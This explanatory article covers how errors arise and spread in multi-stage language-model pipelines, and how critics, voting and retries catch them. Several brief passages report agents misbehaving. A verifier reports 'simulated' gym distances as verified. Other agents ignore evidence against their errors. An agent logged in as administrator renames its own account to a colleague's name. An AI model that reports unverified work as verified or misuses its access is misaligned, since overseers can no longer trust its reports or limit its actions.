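# Detecting errors in language model pipelines: critic agents, majority voting and retries

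## Multi-step language model pipelines and how they are checked

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives. Developers can give it a whole task in one request, or they can split the task into stages and make a separate model call for each, with every stage after the first working on the previous stage's output. The staged arrangement is a pipeline, and a handoff is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. Much of the literature calls each stage an "agent" and the whole pipeline a "multi-agent system", even when every agent is the same model with different instructions.

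Developers usually split a task so that each model call can focus on one part. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, recommends a fixed sequence of stages when "step B needs step A's output", because a call with one narrow job can do it more accurately. The sequence is slower, since each stage has to wait for the one before, and the guide advises trying the whole task as a single call first. Later stages also build on any mistake made in an earlier one.

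### A four-stage example

Suppose that in September 2025 an analyst asks for a short note on how a furniture company's operating margin changed in its last fiscal year. (Operating margin is operating profit divided by revenue.) The company is invented. Its fiscal year ends in June, so the last one is fiscal 2025, and its annual report gives three years of figures, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
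|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 840 | 63 | 7.5% |
| 2024 | 800 | 72 | 9.0% |
| 2023 | 750 | 60 | 8.0% |

A pipeline handles the request in four stages. The first extracts revenue and operating profit from the annual report, the second computes the margins, the third writes the note, and the fourth reviews the note and approves or rejects it. Only the first stage receives the request and the annual report; each later stage gets the text that the previous one passes on. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a financial pipeline with this structure, made up of a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer and a Reviewer. The Reviewer has no source documents, so it can check only whether the text is internally consistent.

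If all goes well, the note reports that the margin fell from 9.0% to 7.5%. But if the extraction stage miscopies the 2025 operating profit as 83 instead of 63, the computing stage correctly divides 83 by 840 and gets 9.9%. The writing stage then reports that the margin rose from 9.0% to 9.9%, perhaps adding a sentence about tighter cost control. The reviewing stage confirms that 83 over 840 is 9.9% and approves the note. An error that is made at one stage and reused by later stages is called a propagated error.

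In the other variant, the extraction stage takes "last fiscal year" to mean fiscal 2024, because 2024 is the last full calendar year, and accurately copies the figures for 2024 and 2023. The note reports that the margin rose from 8.0% to 9.0%. Every number in it matches the annual report, but the analyst meant a different fiscal year. This is a premise-level error, a false assumption that the rest of the work follows correctly. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Isotopes AI, describes one form of it as "correct implementation of misunderstood intent". It also mentions a similar case, in which one model call assumes that the fiscal year ends in December and another assumes March.

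### How errors compound

Let *a* be the probability that a stage does its part correctly. If a pipeline has *n* stages and they succeed or fail independently, the probability that all of them are right is *a* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(all right) = *a*ⁿ

With *a* = 0.95 and five stages, the probability that every stage is right is 0.77, so a pipeline whose stages are each wrong one time in twenty contains an error nearly one time in four. For the four-stage example, the probability is 0.81. Reliability engineers use the same rule for machines in which every part has to work. If the parts differ, they multiply the separate reliabilities, and the product is lower than the reliability of the weakest part. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, apply the rule to lists such as a bill of materials. If each of ten items has a 90% chance of being right,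 the list has only a 35% chance of containing no errors. The expected number of errors is *n*(1 − *a*), which is one for that list.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for task length and find that the chance of a flawless run drops to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*a*) steps. At 95% accuracy per step, that happens by step 14, and at 99%, by step 69. A gain of only four percentage points on a single-step test therefore makes the feasible task about five times as long.

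Sinha and colleagues state that the calculation relies on the simplifying assumptions that each step has the same accuracy regardless of what happened earlier and that no step corrects a previous mistake. Real pipelines can violate both assumptions.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) calls it "repair" when a later stage corrects a wrong answer and "harm" when a later stage spoils a right one. The formula *a*ⁿ already counts harm as an error by the stage that causes it, but it leaves out repair. If the computing stage also had the annual report and replaced the 83 with 63, the note would be right even though one stage had failed. The chance that the final output is right may therefore be higher than *a*ⁿ, which is the chance that every stage is right.

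The independence assumption is harder to justify. If five stages are each right 95% of the time and fail independently, the chance of a flawless run is 77%. That chance rises to 95% if a single misreading makes all the stages fail together, and falls to 75% if no two stages ever fail in the same run. The independent figure is therefore near the bottom of the possible range. Freeman and colleagues call the formula an "intuition pump" rather than a precise bound, and give the example of one misread constraint causing errors in everything that depends on it. They add that such a cascade can push the true figure below *a*ⁿ. That is doubtful if *a* is a stage's accuracy over all runs, because a cascade adds errors to runs that already contained one. A shortfall is more likely if developers measured *a* by testing each stage alone, on short clean inputs, and the stage does worse inside the pipeline.

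Stage accuracies can be multiplied without assuming independence if each one is defined as the stage's probability of being right *given that every earlier stage was right*. By the chain rule of probability, the product is then the exact probability that every stage is right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its reliability bounds this way. The method requires measuring each stage's accuracy on correct inputs inside the pipeline, rather than taking it from a benchmark.

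A more basic objection is that steps differ in how much they matter. The best-known use of the formula concerns tokens, the fragments of words that a model emits one at a time: with a 1% error rate per token, an answer of 100 tokens would be flawless only 37% of the time. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace this argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and reject it. In their view a small number *k* of key tokens carry the real decisions and the rest are close to safe, so that

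P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)ᵏ × (1 − *e*_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the two *e*'s are the error rates of the two groups. If *k* grows more slowly than *n*, reliability falls much more gently than the simple formula implies. They concede that nobody has yet measured all of these quantities together on one benchmark, so this is a proposal about the shape of the curve. It does fit the furniture note. Choosing the year and copying four figures decide whether the note is right, and most of the word choices in the prose do not.

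### Critics, majority votes and retries

A critic is a model call that judges or corrects another call's output. The simplest kind, which Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call a verifier in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, receives a problem and a proposed solution and labels the solution correct or incorrect. Other critics give reasons or rewrite the faulty part. Those of Vijayaraghavan and colleagues can veto work based on criteria that a planning stage wrote down before the work began. A critic can help only if the error is visible in the material it receives and the critic is not prone to the same mistake as the call it is judging. A reviewing stage cannot tell whether a figure should be 83 or 63 without the annual report. With the report it can, provided that it looks the figure up and reads the right line. To catch the wrong-year note, it also needs the analyst's request and must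 interpret "last fiscal year" correctly.

Majority voting needs no judge. The system runs the same call several times, with enough randomness in the model's choice of words for the runs to differ, and keeps the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used form of this, in which the model reasons its way to an answer in each run and only the final answers are counted. The winning answer does not need a majority. If 40% of runs are right and the other 60% are spread over many different wrong answers, the right answer still tends to come first. The method therefore depends on wrong runs giving different answers, and it fails when the runs make the same mistake, a problem known as correlated errors. For example, if most runs wrongly take "last fiscal year" to be 2024, the system will choose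 2024. The method also needs answers that a program can match. Five extraction runs that give the operating profit as 63, 63, 83, 63 and 68 have an obvious winner, but five runs of the writing stage produce five different notes.

A retry is another attempt at a stage, or at the whole task, after a check has rejected the first. Liu and colleagues analyse local retries, in which the system keeps the results it has already accepted and reruns only the current step. It retains the first attempt that passes and gives up if a fixed number of attempts all fail. In a blind retry, the model tries again from the same input. Other retries include the critic's objections, and Anthropic's guide calls this cycle an evaluator-optimizer loop. The guide recommends setting a maximum number of rounds, since a critic can go on finding small faults long after the quality has stopped improving. A retry is useful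 only if a new attempt has a real chance of being correct and the check can distinguish correct results from incorrect ones. The system must also rerun the part that caused the error. If the reviewing stage rejects the 9.9% margin and the system reruns only the computing stage, that stage will divide 83 by 840 and get 9.9% again.

### Counting a check's mistakes

A check can go wrong in two directions. A false accept is a wrong output that passes, and a false alarm is a right output that the check rejects. Suppose the pipeline writes 200 notes, of which 40 are wrong, and the reviewing stage sorts them like this:

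| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong notes | 30 | 10 (false accepts) | 40 |
| Right notes | 16 (false alarms) | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

Recall is the share of wrong notes that the critic rejects, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of rejected notes that are wrong, here 30 of 46, or 65%. The critic accepts 10 of the 40 wrong notes, a false accept rate of 25%, and rejects 16 of the 160 right ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. Some papers report the harmonic mean of precision and recall, called the F1 score, which is 70% here.

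Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 87% in this table, but that figure is of limited use to a developer because a critic that passed every note would score 80% without catching any errors. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about models that look for defects in engineering requirements. When only about a quarter of the items are defective, a model that never flags anything is right 74% of the time.

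A critic's precision depends on how many errors there are to find, so it can fall even when the critic gets no worse. Suppose the pipeline improves until only 20 of the 200 notes are wrong, while the critic's recall and false alarm rate stay the same. The critic now rejects 15 wrong notes and 18 right ones, so its precision drops from 65% to 45%.

For someone who sees only the approved notes, the relevant share is the 144 of 154 passed notes that are right, or 93.5%, compared with 80% before the check. If every blind retry has the same odds as the first attempt, rerunning until a note passes yields a right note 93.5% of the time, however many attempts the budget allows. More attempts do reduce the risk of ending up with no accepted note, as Liu and colleagues point out. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) contrast such imperfect checks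 with a proof checker, a program that passes a mathematical proof only if it is valid. Repeated attempts then take more computing time but never let a wrong proof through.

These papers use "false positive" in two opposite ways. For Shefa and colleagues, and for Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, a positive result means finding a fault, so a false positive is a false alarm. Lu and colleagues and Stroebl and colleagues treat acceptance as the positive result, so their false positive is a false accept. The choice also changes precision, which for the same 200 notes is 65% in the first usage and 93.5% in the second.

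## Propagated errors and premise-level errors

The miscopied 83 and the wrong fiscal year look equally sound to a reviewing stage that sees only the finished furniture note. They have separate names because they behave differently once the reviewer has more material.

A propagated error starts when a stage has the correct inputs it needs but still makes a mistake, and later stages reuse the result. A premise-level error starts with a false assumption about the task, the facts or the plan, and the work built on that assumption is correct. Checking the 83, a propagated error, against the annual report reveals a faulty step. In the wrong-year note, the copying and the arithmetic both pass that check, and the assumption about which year the analyst meant has to change.

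### Five hard cases

The two definitions overlap at the edges, and some cases fit neither comfortably.

| Case | Kind | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscopied figure: the extraction stage writes 83 for 63 | Propagated | The annual report |
| Fabricated fact: the writing stage credits "tighter cost control" | Propagated, once later work relies on it | Perhaps nothing; the report never mentions cost control |
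| Misread request: "last fiscal year" becomes 2024 | Premise-level | The request, read together with the June year-end |
| Defective brief: the analyst types 2024 and means 2025 | Premise-level | Only the analyst's own intention |
| Sound calculation on a false input: 83 ÷ 840 = 9.9% | No new error | Nothing that the computing stage receives |

The misread request also fits the definition of a propagated error, because the extraction stage had sound inputs (the request and a report with a June year-end) and made a mistake. It counts as premise-level here because the mistake concerns what the task is, and everything after it is correct work on the wrong task. A bad plan carried out with correct arithmetic is also a premise-level error.

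Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They needed rules for classifying such cases because annotators in a pilot had disagreed without them. A fault is a defective specification only if the brief was wrong from the start and the agent could not have known. It is a fabrication if the agent asserted something it had never observed, an integration failure if the agent misread or dropped information in the input, and a bad decision if the agent chose wrongly with adequate information. By these rules, the wrong-year note is a misreading or a bad decision, since the June year-end was there to read. Only the analyst's own slip would be a defective specification.

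Some of those runs also show that the label depends on the checker's position in the pipeline. In ten of them, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the team never saw the real question. This was a plain mistake by the manager, which had the right question, but the team received the wrong question as its brief. Similarly, anyone with the annual report can see that the 83 is a copying error, while the computing stage receives it as a given number. Every propagated error is a premise for all the stages after it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors spread between agents, includes this idea in its definition of when an agent has adopted a false claim. The claim must become a "functional premise" of the agent's output, and merely repeating the words does not count.

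### What the checker can see

For someone designing a check, how an error arose matters less than whether the checker has access to anything that contradicts it. If it has nothing like that, a more careful critic with the same material will not help.

Whether a reviewer can catch an error can depend on small choices about what each stage passes on. Suppose the extraction stage also copies the company's operating costs, which were 777. A reviewer without the annual report can now subtract 777 from 840, get 63, and see that 83 cannot be right. Often nothing contradicts a fabrication, so the reviewer has to look for support and treat its absence as a fault, which requires access to the sources.

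A critic can also draw on what it learned in training, so it can sometimes catch a false premise without any documents. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tested a range of models on 51 questions with false assumptions about Islamic law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, challenged 92% of them, while GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted between 18% and 25%. Results were weaker in *RPCBench* (2026), which tests requests for recommendations. Eleven models noticed a flawed premise about 52% of the time without being asked to look for one. When they noticed it, they could usually say where it was.

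In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), instructing a model to challenge premises made it more willing to object but not much better at telling which premises were false. With an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly contested none of the false premises in a set of everyday questions. When instructed to challenge premises, it contested 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions, and in one case it denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. If half the questions had false premises, only 56% of those challenges would be justified. A model also could not learn from its training data which year a particular analyst had in mind.

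Agents also often fail to act on evidence of an error that is in front of them. Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 41 of the 68, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

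Those 60 runs make up 88% of the runs with contradicting evidence, but that figure is weak evidence of how often agents ignore contradictions in general, because the sample contains only failures. If an agent notices a contradiction and fixes the error, the run probably succeeds and is left out of the sample. The labels also come from a language model, Claude, and the study reports no agreement figures with human annotators. The 72% figure is more useful to a designer because it suggests that checking the evidence already available could have caught many failures in these systems.

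### Native errors and accumulation errors

Research on mathematical reasoning has more precise terms for these errors. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a native error as a step that is itself faulty because of a miscalculation or a bad inference. An accumulation error is a step that is valid in isolation but rests on at least one incorrect earlier step. In the furniture note, writing 83 is the native error. The division that gives 9.9% and the sentence that reports a rising margin are both accumulation errors.

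The method begins by asking a model which earlier steps each step depends on. These are the step's premises, ideally the smallest set that is enough to verify it. The model then checks the step's arithmetic on its own and its logic against only those premises. Finally, a program, rather than the model, follows the links and marks every valid step that depends on a faulty one as an accumulation error.

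The comparison was with a model that read the whole solution so far and chose a label for the next step. For incorrect solutions to grade-school word problems, the share of steps that received the right label was:

| Model | Material for the check | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole solution so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Extracted premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
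| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole solution so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Extracted premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

Both models date from 2024. When shown the whole solution, they labelled nearly all the correct steps correctly but missed almost nine in ten accumulation errors, as one would expect from a checker that tends to approve any step that follows from the previous one. Much of the large gain on accumulation errors comes from the program, which finds the steps that depend on a native error once the model has found that error. If the model misses the native error, every step built on it still passes.

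More detections came with more false alarms. On fully correct solutions to harder competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8% when it checked extracted premises. The small Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.9% to 65.4% on the grade-school problems. Mukherjee and colleagues also had GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions and adjust the later steps to match. Models found planted errors easier to detect than real ones. With the whole solution in view, GPT-4o labelled 75.3% of steps correctly in the planted set and 53.8% in the real one. Tests that rely on planted errors may overstate a checker's accuracy. That caution applies to *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025), which deleted a rule from a proof or an ingredient from a recipe and looked for the steps left unsupported. Its method, ARES, kept an F1 score of at least 89% on chains of up to 50 steps,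 while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

Neither kind of error in this scheme is the same as a premise-level error. Mukherjee and colleagues define premises as earlier steps in the written solution, so the graph doesn't include an assumption that nobody wrote down. A checker can examine the claim "fiscal 2024 is the last fiscal year" if the extraction stage writes it, but not if that stage only copies the 2024 figures.

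Published error counts also depend on how each project treats inherited mistakes. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a step as correct if it only restates an earlier error, and as incorrect if it uses the error to reach a further conclusion. Under Mukherjee and colleagues' rules, both would be accumulation errors. *FoE* (2026) traces each derived error back to a root. A later step may reuse either a wrong value or a wrong assumption, so the 83 and the wrong year would fall into the same class. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) uses "premise-level error" more broadly, for any fault in a step before the conclusion, including an invented fact, so the miscopied profit would also count as premise-level.

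### Error accumulation and confidence inflation

In the essay *Are Multi-Agent LLM Workflows Quietly Amplifying Mistakes?*, a developer who writes under the name Ion makes a different distinction, between error accumulation and confidence inflation. Error accumulation means that each agent builds on the previous output without questioning it, until everything else depends on an early wrong assumption. In confidence inflation, the text becomes more organised and authoritative with each stage, whether or not it is right. Ion claims that critics and votes help with accumulation but "do very little for confidence inflation", because reviewers cannot tell where a polished document is weak.

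The essay supports this claim with argument but no measurements, so it is a hypothesis to test. The claim also does not fit neatly into the two kinds of error defined above. Ion's example of accumulation is a wrong assumption that later agents elaborate. This may be a premise-level error, and a critic that never sees the original request may not catch it. The part of the claim about votes is also open to doubt, because a vote produces a count as well as an answer, and a developer could treat five runs out of five as stronger support than three out of five. Whether that count is reliable would need to be tested.

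Some evidence suggests that confidence does not always inflate when agents relay a text. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each with the instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. In a short news article, half of the hedged statements were gone after one relay, which looks like Ion's inflation, while the city's name survived to the end in every run. A second experiment used ten texts on artificial sweeteners with the same content but different degrees of certainty, from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. All of them drifted towards 4.4. The tentative texts became more assertive, and the most emphatic ones lost more than two points.

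The chain therefore inflated confidence only where the original had expressed little. More generally, the final tone barely reflected how certain the original had been, which is arguably worse for a reader deciding what to check. Relaying a text a hundred times is also very different from running a four-stage pipeline in which each stage does new work.

Handoffs can lose information about uncertainty in shorter chains too. In *Lost in Communication*, Emde, Goel and colleagues (2026) had one agent relay another's reply and measured the uncertainty of both with four standard methods. The two uncertainties correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content was fixed. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the problem to the interface between components, which passes an agent's uncertain choice to the next agent without the uncertainty attached.

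### Confidently wrong

People may call a model "confidently wrong" when it states high confidence in a false answer or when it gives the same false answer every time. Stated confidence, agreement across samples and correctness can each be present without the others. For example, five extraction runs might all wrongly take "last fiscal year" to mean 2024, even if each output marks the year as uncertain.

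Stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in their right answers and in their wrong ones. Models were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that the internal parts of models that produce such confidence scores respond to the answer the model has chosen and are largely insensitive to whether it is true.

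Agreement is more informative, but a large majority can still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding analysed runs in which students drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the samples from the full GPT-4.1 agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. A smaller check of Claude Opus 4.7, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, found an error rate of 36% at the same level of agreement. Some of the answer keys may be faulty. Ding also found that part of the agreement came from models favouring certain option positions, so results could differ on open-ended tasks.

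The same problem occurs at lower rates on financial questions, which are closer to the furniture note. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) counted answers that were wrong and identical in meaning across eight resamples. They made up 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14% from Gemma-2-9B and 5% from Llama-3.1-8B, all small models. Qwen3-8B's answers were unanimous on 82% of questions, so about 23% of those answers were wrong.

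In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors. They tested a detector that flags a question when the sampled answers differ in meaning. Its score is how often it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied from sample to sample, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. As models within a family grew larger, the varying errors became much rarer but the self-consistent ones did not. A stronger model may therefore make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them may be ones that majority voting cannot catch.

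### The same error given to one agent or to all

A false premise in a shared input can lead several agents to agree on a wrong answer. Yu, Lu and colleagues tested this in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (November 2026), using questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They had a model make a small, fluent edit to the material, changing a name, date, quantity or relation. In the shared condition, every agent that reads the common input received the altered text, while in the single-agent condition only one agent did.

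They ran both conditions in six workflows: a sequence of stages, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a loop with feedback, and a mesh in which agents exchange messages widely. The agents used three models from Alibaba's Qwen family: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B. A separate judge compared each final answer with the reference answer and counted a refusal to answer as wrong.

When the error was in the shared input, mean accuracy over the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error. The largest model was the most accurate in every workflow before the error was introduced, but it lost 21 to 33 points across the workflows, including voting and debate, when the error was shared. Some workflows lost much less accuracy than others. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the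 mesh and from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop.

Yu and colleagues also built a model, called REPA, that estimates how each agent's output changes when its input contains an error and combines these estimates along the workflow. Its ranking of conditions by how strongly errors reached the final output had a mean correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking. A regression that ignored the workflow and predicted the final output directly from the initial error reached 0.47, so knowing which agents read which outputs helps predict how strongly errors reach the final output.

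The large gap between the two conditions does not establish that premise-level errors are inherently more dangerous than propagated ones, because a shared input also reaches more agents. The number of misled agents could account for most of the gap by itself. For example, if a workflow has six agents and each misled agent lowers performance by the same 2 to 4 points, misleading all six would lower it by 12 to 24 points.

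The conditions also differ in whether any agent still has the correct text. When only one agent has the altered text, any other agent that reads the shared input has the correct version and can use it in a vote or debate. When every agent has the altered text, they can detect the error only from knowledge learned in training, and an agent that reads the passage faithfully will give the wrong answer. An agent that notices something odd and declines to answer scores no better than one that answers incorrectly. Misleading two, three and then four agents would show how much of the damage comes from the number of misled agents alone. Misleading all of the agents but giving one critic the original text would show how much comes from losing the correct version.

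The result does support the narrower conclusion that voting and debate among these models gave little protection when every participant started from the same false text. The five extraction runs in the furniture pipeline would share a false starting text if they all received a brief with the wrong year, but not if one run miscopied a figure and the other four read the annual report themselves.

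## Where errors start and what later stages do to them

When the extraction stage writes 83 for 63, a reviewer with the annual report can catch the mistake by checking one line. By the end of the pipeline, the note may contain only the claim that margins widened because the company controlled its costs, and the reviewer has to work out which figures it is based on before checking them. Singh and Pawar measured how detection changes over the course of a financial pipeline with the same four stages as the furniture example.

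### From a raw figure to an approved conclusion

In one example, the first stage of a pipeline reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second stage computes a rise of 8.3% on the previous year. The third writes of "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewing stage, which has no filings to consult, approves the result as well-structured analysis.

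Each of these steps makes the error harder to trace. A checker can look up the raw figure, but to check the percentage it must find both inputs and redo the division. In the example, a rise of 8.3% to 71.2 implies costs of 65.7 the year before, so the correct figure would give a fall of 4%. The prose therefore explains a rise that never happened. If a later draft keeps the explanation but drops the two numbers, a checker can no longer find the error by redoing the calculation.

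In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini ran all four stages on 140 questions about company filings. Before the second stage read the first stage's output, a program altered 346 figures in it, two or three per question. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 points. The 83 in the furniture note is 32% too high, which would fit within the 15–40% range. GPT-4o, in the role of a forensic auditor, then read each stage's output without the filings and flagged suspicious claims. A second program compared the numbers in each output with the reference answers, the source passages and the first stage's unaltered text.

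| Output checked | GPT-4o | Number-matching program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analysis | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writing | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Review | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 11.6 points when raw figures became calculations and by 7.2 when calculations became prose. The reviewing stage, which mostly edits, lowered it by only another 2.3 points. In the final reports, both checks missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%).

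Singh and Pawar conclude that every error was detectable at the start and that the pipeline made some of them invisible. The first claim is slightly too strong, since the two checks together caught 97.7% at the first stage. The second depends on whether the undetected errors were still in the text, because a judge cannot flag a figure that is no longer there. In a separate run with Gemini 2.5 Flash at every stage and no checks, 96.8% of the altered figures were present after the first stage and only 60.7% at the end. GPT-4o flagged 176 errors in the final versions of the GPT-4o-mini reports. If the same share of altered figures dropped out of those reports, about 210 remained, and GPT-4o's detection rate for figures still in the text may not have fallen at all.

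That calculation makes the pipeline look better than it is, because it counts only the false figures that survive. A later stage can drop a false figure but keep the ratio or conclusion that depends on it, which is the most dangerous case for a reader. Detection rates therefore fell partly because later stages hid errors and partly because they removed them.

### Stronger models at the first stage

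Singh and Pawar also gave the first stage's output, where the errors are still raw numbers, to four other models.

| Model | All errors caught | Dollar amounts | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 69.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 85.6% | 98.0% |

Errors in percentages were easier to catch because adding several points to a growth rate or a margin often produces an implausible value, whereas a large company's costs could well be 15% higher than they are. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling, since a model that judges only by plausibility cannot catch a plausible false number. This holds for a figure that nothing else in the output contradicts. But 87% is only the best score among five models. A larger model might do better by remembering the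 published accounts of well-known companies, though that would not help with obscure ones.

They project that the Qwen model would catch 60–65% of the errors at the last stage, assuming its detection rate would decline as GPT-4o's did, but they did not test this. The comparison also omits the models' false alarm rates, so a model playing a suspicious auditor could score well by flagging most of the numbers it sees.

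A program made all 346 errors by randomly shifting a few figures and leaving the rest of the extraction unchanged. A total might therefore no longer match its parts, which gives a judge a clue. A model that misunderstands "last fiscal year" copies a complete set of figures from the wrong column, and those figures agree with one another. The detection rates therefore do not carry over to such premise-level errors, which a judge without the filings or the request would probably catch less often.

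### Where errors start in failed runs

The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied contain errors that the agents made themselves. Claude read the full record of each run and identified the earliest error that contributed to the final failure.

| Kind of origin | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabricated fact, result or placeholder | 25 | 26% |
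| Misread or dropped information | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handoff or coordination | 8 | 8% |
| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7 | 7% |
| Defective brief | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an external system | 1 | 1% |

Premise-level errors were not rare, even though few briefs were defective. In 71 of the runs, the first error was in the system's own understanding of the task, such as its plan, its list of known facts or its belief about what a web page showed. Agents then worked from that mistaken understanding.

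The mix of errors that start failures also depends on the system. Fabrications started 39% of the failures in CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of agents with expert roles, but only 7% in Magentic-One, where one agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code.

Most faults entered early. In the 88 runs from the larger of the study's two collections, the median fault began 18% of the way through the run. The failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, or about two-thirds of the run. The instructions asked for the earliest fault, which shifts the estimate of where faults began towards the start.

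Existing human labels provide a partial check on Claude's annotations. They mark the "decisive" step in each of the 88 runs, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude placed the error's origin at that step in 40 runs, at an earlier step in 37 and at a later one in 11. When Claude placed it earlier, the plan or list of facts usually already contained the false assumption, and the decisive step acted on it.

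A developer who looks for the most visibly damaged output may therefore blame the wrong stage. Yu and colleagues tested this by disabling one agent in a workflow and trying to identify it from the agents' behaviour. A method that considered only how much each agent's work changed identified the disabled agent 43% of the time. Their own method, which subtracts the change an agent would inherit from earlier agents, identified it 77% of the time and reduced false alarms from 23% to 5%. They describe this result as exploratory.

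In some failed runs, no agent wrote the final answer. A text search of the larger collection's original logs showed that a model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrating agent in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer itself.

### Unused evidence and failed responses

Wang and colleagues describe a run, from a different collection, in which an agent kept a false belief despite evidence against it. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, addressed to Alex, and waited for a reply. Two of the agent's observations showed what had gone wrong, but for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting.

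Evidence against the error was present in 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%) but usually went unused. In 32 of those 68 runs, the evidence was already available when the error first occurred, so an agent could have avoided the error.

A deviation was flagged in 29 runs (31%). The agent that made the error, or its orchestrator, flagged it in 17 of these runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three. In another 14 runs, an agent expressed doubt, with a remark such as "please verify", but the doubt was not followed up.

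Thirty-four runs included a response, usually a new plan or a retry. No response completely removed the false state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the agents returned to the same loop in a slightly different form.

The count of zero is partly explained by the sample, which contains only failures. A fault that a response had fully removed would not normally have been recorded as the origin of a failure. The way the responses failed is more informative, and suggests that a system has to correct the information it has stored as well as its next action.

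These findings make some premise-level errors look easier to deal with. The pipeline often holds material that contradicts a false premise, as the June year-end in the annual report contradicts the wrong-year note, so the user may not be the only one who can correct the premise. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught most of the failures.

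The 72% covers errors of every kind, not only false premises. Contradicting evidence was less common in CaptainAgent (64% of runs) than in Magentic-One (90%). The CaptainAgent teams that received a garbled task from their manager had little to check it against.

### Errors that begin in the planning stage

Barrak tested pipelines with a planner, an executor and a critic on multiple-choice questions. The "planner" in this study gives a first answer to the question rather than a plan. The executor then sees the question and that answer, and the critic sees the question and both earlier answers. First answers were wrong at these rates:

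| Model in the planner role | AGIEval (standardised exams) | PythonIO (programming) | LogiQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
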